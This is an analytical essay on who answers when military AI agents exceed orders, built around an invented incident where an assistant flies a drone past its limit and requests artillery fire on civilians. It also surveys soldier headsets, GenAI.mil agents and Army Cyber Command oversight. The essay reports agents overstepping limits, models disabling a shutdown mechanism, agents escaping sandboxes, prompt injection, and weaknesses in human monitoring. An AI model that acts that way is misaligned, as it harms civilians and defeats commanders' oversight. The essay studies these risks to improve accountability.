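# Who is accountable when a soldier's AI assistant acts beyond its orders

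## Orders, chains of command and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps and carries them out itself, using tools such as messages, software or drones. Armed forces have begun using such agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Military law and custom developed around people giving orders to other people. It is much less clear who is accountable when an agent does something nobody ordered.

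### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A sergeant's patrol is hidden near a river crossing. It has an AI assistant, an AI agent that takes its instructions from the one person or team it works for. This one can steer two small unarmed drones and message the artillery. The sergeant tells it to watch the crossing, report vehicles and stay on the patrol's side of the river. The sergeant has also told it the company commander's aim, which is to learn who uses the crossing without giving the patrol away.

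A vehicle drives over to the far bank. The assistant sends a drone after it, and a few minutes later sends the artillery a request for fire in the patrol's name. The sergeant is reachable the whole time but hears about neither step. The battery fires, and the shells kill civilians.

None of the five parties involved asked for fire on that vehicle. The sergeant gave the assistant its order. The company commander had approved its link to the artillery some weeks before. The battery officer ordered the guns to fire in response to a request that looked like any other from that patrol. A private company built the system, and a procurement office bought it.

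### Orders, intent and the chain of command

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines an order as a communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates. Orders go out of date quickly in war, so commanders add their intent, a statement of purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when the orders do not cover the situation. Under the manual, this statement should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, within that intent. The manual's main example is Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy they found nearby without waiting to regroup, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

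The manual requires subordinates to act on their own initiative when their orders no longer fit the situation. If there is time, they should first try to reach the commander. If they cannot, or if waiting would lose a brief opportunity, they must depart from their orders, and when in doubt they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

A human scout who had followed the vehicle over the river might have had some defence, because the commander might have wanted to know where it went and there might have been no time to ask. The request for fire is different, because shelling the far bank reveals to everyone there that somebody is watching, which the commander wanted to avoid. An agent acts beyond its orders when neither an order nor any reasonable reading of the commander's intent authorised the action. The fire request was beyond the assistant's orders by that test,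 and the flight across the river probably was too, since it broke an explicit limit while the sergeant was there to ask.

In a chain of command, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority they are given. According to the U.S. Army manual, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they still answer for what their subordinates do. If a human scout had called in the fire, there would be at least two people to question, the scout and whoever was in command. With the assistant in the scout's place, there is no scout to question. Military writers disagree about whether such an agent is a tool or a kind of subordinate, but it can't be punished on either view.

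Blaming someone assumes that they understood the order and could have obeyed it. Punishment takes away their freedom, rank or pay, and soldiers know this before they act. An operator can switch an agent off, and its maker can retrain it. These repairs may well prevent a repetition, but an army cannot count on the threat of them to deter the next agent, and they give the families of the dead nobody who answers to them.

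Governments have so far held to the same view. A United Nations expert group has been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and its draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), keeps states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible for their decisions, since responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, welcomed this wording in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that chains of command must always be human. The draft rules out holding the assistant accountable but does not choose among the other five candidates.

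### How an agent differs from earlier automation

Older battle-management software could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter or a battery ran low, but someone had to anticipate each condition and program it or train the system on it before deployment. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) contrasts this software with agents that run on large language models. During an operation, a commander can tell such an agent in plain words that one of several trucks may hold a hostage, and the agent can search all the sensor data for signs of which one.

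Davidovic traces the difference to four features: initiative, interpretation, setting sub-goals, and memory. All four could have played a part at the river. The assistant launched a drone without asking. It had to decide what "report vehicles" covered. It may have broken its task into smaller ones, such as finding out where the vehicle was going. And it may have remembered an earlier mission in which a similar vehicle turned out to be hostile. A simple motion sensor at the crossing would only have registered the vehicle. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the change as a shift from a passive tool to an "active executor".

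A second difference concerns the company commander most. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent of this kind exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander has granted it. The commander may have approved the artillery link so that the assistant could pass on the sergeant's requests. If the software also let the assistant write such requests itself, the commander gave it more authority than anyone had decided to give.

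*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks a target without anyone having to approve the strike. The assistant is not a killer robot in this usual sense, because the patrol's drones carry no weapons and a human officer gave the order to fire. Rules for autonomous weapons might therefore not cover this case at all. There are no binding rules yet, and in November 2026 the states in the UN talks agreed only to continue working for two more years.

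A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person watches and can stop it. The sergeant was nominally on the loop. The battery officer was in the loop and approved the strike, but this approval was a weak check because the officer believed the sergeant had seen the target and asked for fire.

Effective supervision requires an accurate picture of the system, the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. Richard and colleagues collect considerable evidence that automation weakens these conditions. People assigned to monitor a system notice failures later, and they approve more readily as approval becomes routine. Davidovic goes further, concluding that human judgment no longer has real effect in the parts of an attack where these agents work, and that some of the agents are therefore unfit for lethal settings.

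Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, for instance that software checks every high-consequence action against fixed rules before the agent can carry it out. A rule that no fire request leaves the patrol without the sergeant's confirmation would probably have stopped this request. Davidovic's worry would then apply to the confirmation itself, since a tired sergeant reading a confidently worded summary may simply press yes.

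### Four causes of the same act

The assistant may have misread its order. Suppose it took "report vehicles" to include reporting them to the artillery, and the only message it could send on that link was a request for fire. Such a misreading is plausible. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal assistants under many configurations, found that agents occasionally took ambiguous instructions to extremes without asking the user, even deleting files or messages in bulk.

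It may also have malfunctioned. A faulty position reading could have placed the vehicle next to the patrol, or the message tool could have failed and set off a series of senseless attempts to recover. *CONTRA* records cases like the second, in which an agent whose tool had failed made things worse by sending many follow-up e-mails. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates AI failures that systematically pursue a wrong goal from nonsensical actions that further no goal, and a malfunction belongs in the second group.

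An enemy may have tampered with the assistant. Text that a language model reads can work as both information and instruction, so someone who plants a command in a document or message that the agent will read can sometimes control what it does next. An enemy who wanted to discredit the patrol's army could have hidden such a command in radio traffic that the assistant was monitoring.

The assistant may also have been misaligned, meaning that it pursued an objective other than those its makers or users intended. If training had rewarded it for destroyed vehicles, it might have requested fire at the river even though it had interpreted the sergeant's order correctly. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, ran simulations on models from six developers and distinguished misalignment from harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request. Harmful compliance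 at the river would mean that the sergeant had wanted the strike, so the assistant would not have exceeded its orders.

These causes overlap. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents to the people who run them, groups misreading a goal with pursuing it too hard. An assistant that tried to find out everything about every vehicle would fit there, somewhere between a misread order and an aim of its own. The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it went against the user's intent and proceeded, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

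Both the remedy and the blame depend on why the assistant exceeded its orders. A simple filter on fire requests should prevent a repetition if the assistant was merely confused, but an assistant that was working against its orders may find a way round the filter. A vague order points towards the sergeant as the person responsible, and faulty training points towards the maker. If someone planted a command, investigators would need to ask who left the channel open.

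### Why investigators may not be able to tell

Any of the four causes can produce the same drone track and the same message. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that reorders a force's priorities. It may have correctly taken in new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and its output is the same in both cases. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper that tries out investigative methods in six test environments, likewise starts from the problem that behaviour alone does not establish misalignment.

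First impressions have both overstated and understated how serious an AI's behaviour was. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes ten alarming cases that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, against instructions. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

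Anthropic made the opposite error in 2026. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, and in July the company attributed this largely to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis, found biased reasoning and recklessness, and called both misalignment. It also conceded that it had relied too much on a model's stated beliefs. Yet it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, so even in this case "misalignment" does not mean a separate goal.

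The company used four methods and lists weaknesses in each. Investigators can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but that record is incomplete. They can question the model, but the wording changes the answers. When the question came as a private note, 27% of one model's replies acknowledged possible real-world harm, compared with 13% otherwise. They can edit the record and rerun the model from that point, but they can't exactly reproduce the original conditions. They can also examine the model's internal activity, but the tools for this sometimes produce false explanations.

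All of this depends on good records. Investigators need at least the full transcript and a copy of the agent's files, and even then a replay is hard if the agent dealt with live outside systems, as the assistant did. Logs record what an agent did and which stored items it used, but not which item caused the action. To trace a planted command, investigators would need a record of where each item in memory came from, and Richard and colleagues find that developers seldom keep one. The maker may be the only party with full access to the model and the tools to study it, but it is also one of the five parties whose conduct is in question.

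### Four kinds of answerability

Individuals bear criminal responsibility. To convict someone, a court must find that a crime took place and, as a rule, that the accused had a guilty state of mind. The sergeant, the company commander and the battery officer are the obvious candidates for prosecution. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under his or her effective control, which means having the practical ability to prevent or punish those crimes. It is disputed whether this doctrine can apply to the acts of software.

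Military accountability is a commander's duty to answer to superiors for everything in the command, and it does not require a crime. Superiors enforce it by relieving, reprimanding or disciplining the commander. The company commander could be relieved of command over the river strike even if every prosecutor declined the case. Because the threshold is much lower, this is probably the most likely of the four forms of accountability to fall on a named person.

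The state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, chiefly to other states, and may owe reparation when that conduct breaks international law, even if no guilty individual has been found. The procurement office's role falls mainly under state responsibility because it buys on the state's behalf, though its officials can also face discipline. The manufacturer is accountable through contracts and product liability, usually by paying money. The paragraph of CCW GGE LAWS that rules out assigning responsibility to machines names states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not companies.

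One event can trigger all four. It can also leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Suppose the sergeant's order was clear, the company commander had a sensible reason for the artillery link, and the battery officer could not have known that software had written the request. If investigators then cannot establish why the assistant requested fire, a criminal court may be unable to convict anyone, but the dead civilians' government can still demand an answer from the state that fired.

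## Assistants for individual soldiers: smart glasses and self-built agents

American troops are getting AI assistants in two ways. The Army is paying companies to build headsets that link infantry soldiers to sensors, maps and drones, and at least one of these companies wants soldiers to command AI agents through its device. The Department of War has also opened a platform on which any of its staff can build an agent for everyday work. Soldiers already have agents in large numbers through this platform, but the assistant in the river incident more closely resembles what the headset makers hope to offer.

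### What the headsets do now

The Army calls its headset programme Soldier Borne Mission Command. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reports that the Army wants a day and night "situational awareness and mission command platform" for troops on foot, at company level and below. That would include both the sergeant and the company commander in the river incident.

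Microsoft built an earlier headset, IVAS, but soldiers complained about its weight and said it made them nauseous. According to UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets*, evaluators found that essential functions sometimes failed, and Congress refused further orders in 2022. The defence company Anduril took over the contract in April 2025. The Army has since dropped all plans to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E.

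In September 2025 the Army gave Anduril $159 million and the startup Rivet $195 million to build prototypes of a successor. Elbit America later joined as a third supplier (Defense Daily, *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*).

Rivet's Hard Spec is a thick pair of glasses with a cable that runs around the soldier's existing helmet. The contract covers 470 devices, and Rivet had delivered the first 70 by October 2026, its chief executive, Dave Marra, said in Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The company first focused on providing information for navigation and targeting. It has since added technical work, where the glasses would replace a paper manual by showing a trained mechanic the right procedure.

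Anduril first planned EagleEye as a protective helmet with all the electronics inside, but the prototypes it brought to the Army in 2026 are closer to Rivet's. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) lists their parts: glasses developed with Meta and Oakley, a sensor bar that folds down over them at night, and a computer, battery and controller that the soldier carries. Quay Barnett, who manages this business at Anduril, put the number of prototypes in the "low hundreds". Anduril still owns them and does not count them as formal deliveries.

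Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried the Anduril prototypes at the company's Seattle test site around the beginning of August 2026. Two weeks later, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to publish the soldiers' comments. Barnett acknowledged that the design was not right for night use. Anduril will deliver 170 prototypes of the next version, which will have digital night vision. Testing is due to start in late January or early February 2027. Barnett expects the Army could choose a design and order production in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Most of the public evidence so far on how well the headsets work comes from the people selling them, but the testing office has promised to cover the programme in future annual reports.

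The functions that matter most for accountability are still plans. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in 2025 that users would want to use the headset to control drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they have a target and then dive into it). Barnett said that advanced software would arrive in 2027, and he did not mention agents in his account of the Ranger tests. Rivet describes agent control as a longer-term goal.

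Anduril is paying for voice control out of its own research budget because the Army's specification does not include it. Barnett thinks the most advanced AI models, worn on the body, could do much more than the programme originally required. He may be right, but the Army could then buy a function for which it never wrote a requirement. Richard and colleagues warned that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools make possible. If voice control arrives as an extra, perhaps nobody in the Army will have had to decide what a spoken order is allowed to trigger.

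### One instruction, step by step

Marra told Military Times that he wants to move from asking an AI questions to "asking an agent to go do something on my behalf". Eventually, he said, an agent and a robot should be able to "task each other", and soldiers would talk to them "in common language, not command language". In his example, a soldier tells a drone there is a target over a hill and asks it to orbit, scout the area and send back video.

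He did not explain what would happen between the request and the flight. If an agent sits between the soldier and the drone, it would have to do roughly the following:

1. It interprets "that hill". The glasses give the agent "eyes and ears", as Marra puts it, so it may know where the soldier is looking. If there are two ridges in view, it has to pick one or ask.
2. It interprets "target" and passes the word on. The soldier may mean only something worth a look, but to an artillery crew a target is something to hit. If the agent puts a target symbol on a shared map, people who never heard the sentence may take it for a confirmed enemy.
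3. It adds a height, a distance and a duration, since the soldier gave none. A low orbit produces better video and is more likely to give the patrol away.
4. It passes the order to a drone as coordinates and flight commands. Any limit that the soldier set earlier has to survive this translation, because the drone gets positions and no reasons.
5. It interprets "reconnoitre" again when something changes. If the vehicle under the drone drives off, the word might or might not cover following it.
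6. It adds an order of its own if the drone runs low on power and asks for relief. The agent sends a second drone, and no person has asked for that flight.
7. It passes the video back, and perhaps adds a summary or picks out a clip. The soldier then supervises the whole operation on the basis of what the agent selected.

The agent is most likely to go beyond its orders when the vehicle moves or the drone needs relief, because the soldier gave no instructions for either. Unlike a human scout cut off from the commander, an agent that talks to the soldier through smart glasses can nearly always ask, unless the enemy is jamming the link. So when it doesn't ask, the cause looks more like a design decision than an emergency, which suggests that whoever set the threshold for asking is accountable. That threshold is hard to set, because an agent that checks every detail is useless in a fight, and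 a soldier who gets twenty questions an hour will start saying yes to all of them.

Marra's preference for ordinary speech also has a drawback, because fixed radio phrases leave less to interpret and make it easier to establish afterwards what the order was. If the soldier said "check that out", investigators will have only three vague words and the agent's interpretation of them. The agent could reduce this problem by reading its plan back before acting, including the height, the duration and whether it will follow a moving vehicle. That would take a few seconds and leave a record of what the soldier agreed to.

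Mutual tasking is harder to fit into a chain of command. When a drone tasks an agent and the agent tasks a second drone, the soldier who spoke first is the nearest person in the chain, but may not know that the second drone exists. The log would have to show which orders came from the soldier and which came from the machines. Otherwise every flight will look as if the soldier ordered it, much as the fire request at the river looked as if it came from the sergeant.

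The agent would choose better in all seven steps if it were given the commander's intent. Smack Technologies, a California startup, is working on something close to this with a wrist-worn screen for troops who cannot reach their commanders. In Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026), its chief executive, Andy Markoff, said the company is "essentially encoding commander's intent", including constraints and arrangements with neighbouring units. He said the aim is to inform the wearer's decisions, not to have the AI make them. In September 2026 the device had been in development for about four months, and he expected a working prototype within a year.

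If this works, an agent could in principle check whether a low orbit fits the aim of staying hidden. But someone would have to enter the intent into the software and keep it up to date. An outdated intent could lead an agent to act wrongly even if it followed the software exactly, and investigators would then also have to question whoever entered or maintained that intent.

### Pilots and uncrewed wingmen

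Air forces are moving towards a similar arrangement. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display meant to turn fighter pilots into one-person command centres. The company expects them to direct swarms of drones as well as fly. Novelly (2026) reports in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* that Anduril won the US Air Force's contract for uncrewed wingmen in mid-2026 and within weeks was pitching an autonomous tiltrotor to accompany Army helicopters.

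The pilot and the sergeant are both limited as supervisors because they have a dangerous job to do while they watch the machines. Their legal positions may differ, because an armed wingman comes under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, while an infantry assistant like the one at the river might not.

### Agents that staff build themselves

GenAI.mil, the Department of War's generative AI platform, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. In early 2026 the department added Agent Designer, which all 3 million staff can use to build their own assistants with "absolutely no coding experience", according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. These agents can carry out several steps and draw on several data sources. The department's examples were reports on completed operations, memos drafted from images, and apps that analyse financial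 data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own 'custom AI assistants'* reports that the tool came with some ready-made agents.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. Officials gave figures in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, in an announcement by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026), and at a conference covered in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The latest user figure is from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

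| Date in 2026 | Users | Agents built | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | more than 1.2 million in total | 100,000 | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | over 1.6 million in total | "hundreds of thousands" | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million in total | more than 100,000 | Edwards |
| 24 September | more than 2 million in one week | no figure | Graham |

The two figures for agents in late June can both be true, but they are an imprecise basis for supervision. They also don't separate agents in daily use from ones tried once and abandoned. These officials didn't say how many people had received training. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps' work on AI, called training "really the key" to wider use, but he gave no number either.

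The platform handles controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government restricts. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, said in June that the department was looking at higher classification levels. Edwards also reports that the platform already hosts companies' tools at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified work, so the exact boundary is unclear.

Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, told MeriTalk that the department was using agents for paperwork and not putting them "at the pointy end of the spear." The published examples mostly fit that description, but paperwork and operations are hard to separate in an army. A task force that embeds with units built an agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, and it cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help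 Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The same team built a Spot Report Agent for the White House's World Cup task force. With it, a report that used to take about 20 minutes took 90 seconds, so officials had longer to organise a response. People act on such reports, so an error can matter a great deal.

### Who supervises a shared agent

The department's launch announcement says that staff can share their agents with teams "for immediate deployment". It does not say who must approve an agent first, who monitors it afterwards, or who takes it over when its builder leaves. Separate instructions may well settle these points. Directive 3000.09 probably does not, since a report-writing agent is not a weapon. Army Cyber Command has a qualification scheme for its own agents, but those have assigned jobs, and an agent built by a soldier may not have one.

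Suppose a corporal in the river patrol's company built an agent to turn radio messages into spot reports, shared it with everyone, and then moved to another unit. Months later the agent starts filling in missing details, and "vehicle, unidentified" becomes "enemy vehicle" in a report that the battery officer reads. The soldiers who use the agent see a tidy report and may never have read the instructions the corporal wrote for it, and the company commander may not know the agent exists.

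Under the Army's own manual, the commander still answers for what the agent does. That settles military accountability on paper, but it doesn't ensure that anyone supervises the agent. The corporal understood the agent best while still in the company, but a corporal can't order a lieutenant to stop using a convenient tool. The commander can, but may know very little about any of the perhaps dozens of such agents in the company. Giving every shared agent a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops working unless someone renews it, would help with both problems and take little effort.

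Even an agent that works properly can produce something nobody authorised. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units will face readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer identifies the force's weak points and may be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. If it leaks, it will be hard to find anyone who did something wrong, because the owners of the data all followed their rules and the person who asked had an ordinary planning question. The most plausible person to blame is whoever connected the four sources, and almost any GenAI.mil user could do that.

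The pressure to use these tools also affects who deserves the blame. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has made GenAI.mil mandatory. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told a conference in April that staff are "pressurized to use it" and are innovating on their own. When one short-handed team owed Congress a report, he told them to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could, and he was delighted with the result. If the report had been wrong, the team could fairly have said they were following his instructions. A corporal whose superiors had pushed the platform could say much the same about a faulty agent.

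## AI agents with assigned jobs in US Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command runs and defends the US Army's computer networks and attacks those of adversaries. It assigns AI agents to posts much as it assigns soldiers, giving each agent a specialist's job, training for that job and people who check its work. The corporal's agent that changed "vehicle, unidentified" to "enemy vehicle" had none of these. The public account of the command's arrangement is the fullest from any armed force, but nearly all of it comes from its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who described the arrangement at two conferences in August and October 2026.

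The command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to work only on AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026), it has about eight to ten members, soldiers and civilians, under a lieutenant colonel. Within about 45 days they had agents that copied human workflows. Eubank has deliberately avoided the big AI companies' most advanced models, partly because of their running costs. Because the command trains the agents itself, with some support from industry, blame for faulty training would point to the command, and not to the private company that built the assistant, as it would have at the river.

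### From job description to live network

To prepare an agent to work as a host analyst, a specialist who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder, the task force starts with the job qualification record for the human role, which lists what a person must be able to do. The agent then trains to the same standard as people, Eubank said in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). It practises in a sandbox, a closed-off system where its mistakes can do little harm. TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that the agent's qualification must be approved before it gets a mission.

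The agent then works on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network while a human watches. Human operators check its results before it moves on to the next task. If it made a mistake, they teach it the right way to do the task, and it retrains.

Eubank told the August conference that because every agent trains in a work role, "there's no rogue things going on here". A clear role doesn't guarantee this, since the assistant at the river had one too. A work role limits what the command asks of an agent, but what the agent can do depends on its tools and access rights.

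The command may also learn less from an agent's qualification than from a person's. When a young soldier passes a test, the examiners can assume the soldier has many abilities they didn't test. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the RAND Corporation, says that a 19-year-old Marine corporal has the "deep world knowledge" to recognise a bad idea, and that current public AI does not. He may be underrating recent models, but an agent can still be excellent at the tasks tested and poor at a related task that no examiner thought to include.

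Qualifications also go out of date. In Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026), Eubank says that today's network will not be the one "you see in 90 days". An agent that qualified in May could be working on a rather different network by September. Human analysts have the same problem, but they are probably more likely to tell someone when they no longer recognise the network.

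Retraining works best when the agent misunderstood its task. If an enemy planted a command in something the agent read, retraining may leave the agent open to the same attack. Brian Hermann, who manages the buying of cyber systems at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), calls such poisoning "the risk" in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*. If the team corrects the agent on the same day and overwrites the old version, investigators also lose the best means of finding out why it went wrong. Saving a copy first would take almost no effort. Eubank also doesn't say whether a retrained agent has to qualify again, although it may now behave differently on tasks it used to do well.

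### How much a daily check covers

By August the command had an agent red team, which plays the attacker to test defences, and 17 "agentic mission elements". Such elements search the Pentagon's network every day. DefenseScoop seems to include cyber protection elements in the 17, while AFCEA lists them separately, and neither gives the number of agents in an element.

On 12 October Eubank said that the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles in analytic support and network analysis (MeriTalk, 2026). Human Cyber Protection Teams defend military networks and hunt for intruders on them. Mapping out a team of agents does not mean it is in use. In a complete team, agents would presumably build on each other's findings, so an early mistake could pass through several agents before a person saw the result.

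Eubank said in August that humans were "in and on the loop". In October he said that a human in the loop safeguards all the work, which would normally mean that a person approves each action. But he described a daily routine in which every machine team checks in with its human team and the humans review its work, which is closer to an audit than to approval.

The agents' speed makes this difference large. Ceder, reporting for Military Times, quotes Eubank's claim that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, one day of the agent's work equals about three months of an officer's. Nobody can check all of that each day, so checkers have to pick samples or rely on the agent's own summary. Suppose an agent closes 2,000 security alerts as harmless in a day, and a checker reopens 50 at random. If the agent wrongly closed one alert, the checker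 has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it.

Checking an agent's work afterward may be acceptable if the agent only reads records, because the human team can look at them again. It is much harder to accept if the agent can disconnect a computer or change a setting, because other people may spend most of a day dealing with the consequences before the check.

### How the governance board decides

A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised, according to Ceder. Staff first watch the agent do routine work. For each task, they then ask whether the agent can manage alone or whether the task is "still something a human should check", as Eubank put it in a quote published by MeriTalk. Because the board decides task by task, the host analyst agent might one day sort records alone but still need approval to shut down a machine. In October Eubank said that all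 work still had a human in the loop, so the board had apparently not yet approved any task for unsupervised work.

The board probably predates the task force. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article on the Army's website, describes an AI Governance Board at the command that began by overseeing an automated document reviewer. In its roadmap at that time, the command expected semi-autonomous agents by 2033. Fifteen months later, agents were working on the live network and the command was discussing which tasks they could do alone.

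Neither Ceder nor Roman gives the board's criteria. It matters how many error-free runs a task needs, who sits on the board, and whether the board's permission expires when the agent or the network changes. The board may have had little existing guidance to draw on. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* cites a Pentagon information centre that knew of no official policy specifically on agentic AI.

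Hermann described a gradual path for DISA. People would first approve each defensive rule that an AI system proposed, and as their confidence grew, they would let some rules take effect immediately. He also said the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale.

War could shorten this process. In April 2026 the Army and technology executives worked through an imagined Pacific crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked faster than people could respond. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, Eubank afterwards wanted his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", and Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation. There is a good argument for varying it, because waiting for a person's approval is also a decision, and in a fast attack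 it may mean losing the network.

The argument against it is that agents would get the most freedom in wartime, when conditions are least like those in which they earned it. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) finds that defensive agents trained by trial and error make quick tactical decisions well but struggle with unfamiliar networks. The board could reduce the problem by testing agents under wartime conditions before it writes the wartime rule.

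Suppose the board releases a task, the human team stops checking it as the board allowed, and the agent then cuts a field hospital off from its supply system. Each board member could say the decision was collective. Eubank would answer for it as commander, but investigators would also want to know who on the board supported the release and what evidence they had seen, which a signed record of each decision would show.

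### Eubank's two assurances

Eubank said in August, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," and added that humans are responsible for all risk. In military usage, assuming a risk means deciding that an action is worth the harm that could result. Eubank is well placed to know whether the command has given any agent that permission, so there is little reason to doubt him on this point.

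When the host analyst agent closes an alert as harmless, it takes a small risk that the alert was real. If no person reviews that alert, the agent has in effect made the decision alone, regardless of policy. Eubank's rule also doesn't identify which human is responsible. It could be the operator who checked the work, the task force that trained the agent, or Eubank.

He gave his other assurance in October, saying that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and crediting the command's "tight framework", according to The Vanguard USA, which draws on DefenseScoop's reporting. He also said the agents are basic and "only allowed to do so much". These limits make his claim more plausible, because they leave the agents few chances to stray, but they also make the record a weaker guide to what the agents would do with more freedom.

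Eubank's public statement has some value because he is the officer who would have to answer for a failure. It shows that he did not know of any case he would call straying, or at least that he was willing to risk his reputation by saying there were none. If a case from before October comes to light, people can hold the statement against him.

Eubank's statement doesn't rule out that an agent strayed without anyone noticing. It also depends on what counts as straying. Eubank readily says that agents make mistakes, but he did not explain how he distinguishes a mistake from straying. If an agent searched a part of the network outside its task, that could be recorded in the training log as an error, and his statement would still be true in the sense he meant.

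The length of the record matters too. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. Suppose each of the 17 elements had made one search a day for 100 days, or 1,700 searches, and none had strayed. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in about 570, or roughly one case a month across the 17 elements. If the human checkers notice only half of all cases, the rate could be twice as high. These figures are invented for illustration because the reports of Eubank's remarks give no number of runs. Similar agents also tend to fail in similar ways, so their runs are not really independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

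Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". Each time the command reduces them, it needs to start a new count, because the old count covers agents that worked under tighter limits.

The command builds, trains, examines and supervises the agents, and reports on the results. AI companies were also confident in their sandboxes, and several had to disclose in 2026 that agents had escaped and hacked other organisations. Anthropic's retraction of its first diagnosis shows that an organisation can misjudge its own agents even after investigating them. Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point see a general "control deficit" in which the abilities of cyber agents are growing faster than the means of governing them. Their paper is a reason to want evidence beyond Eubank's word, though it doesn't contradict him, because they did not audit Task Force Lexington.

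Outsiders could test the human teams by planting deviations in the agents' work without telling them. Eubank's statement would be much stronger evidence if the teams caught 95 out of 100, but would mean very little if they caught 30.

### Project Griffin

The command's agents mostly look for problems, and people respond to them. Project Griffin, an Army pilot, is meant to let software respond as well. The Army received 108 submissions and in October chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, for a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* and The Vanguard USA. Eubank said Task Force Secure, a part of his command, would run the resulting system.

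In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), the Army's requirements include seven kinds of response, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to repairing weak software. The Army also wants:

- a complete automatic record of every action
- confidence thresholds that officials can set, adjust and audit
- a master switch that stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds
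- an undo function for commands that the agents have triggered

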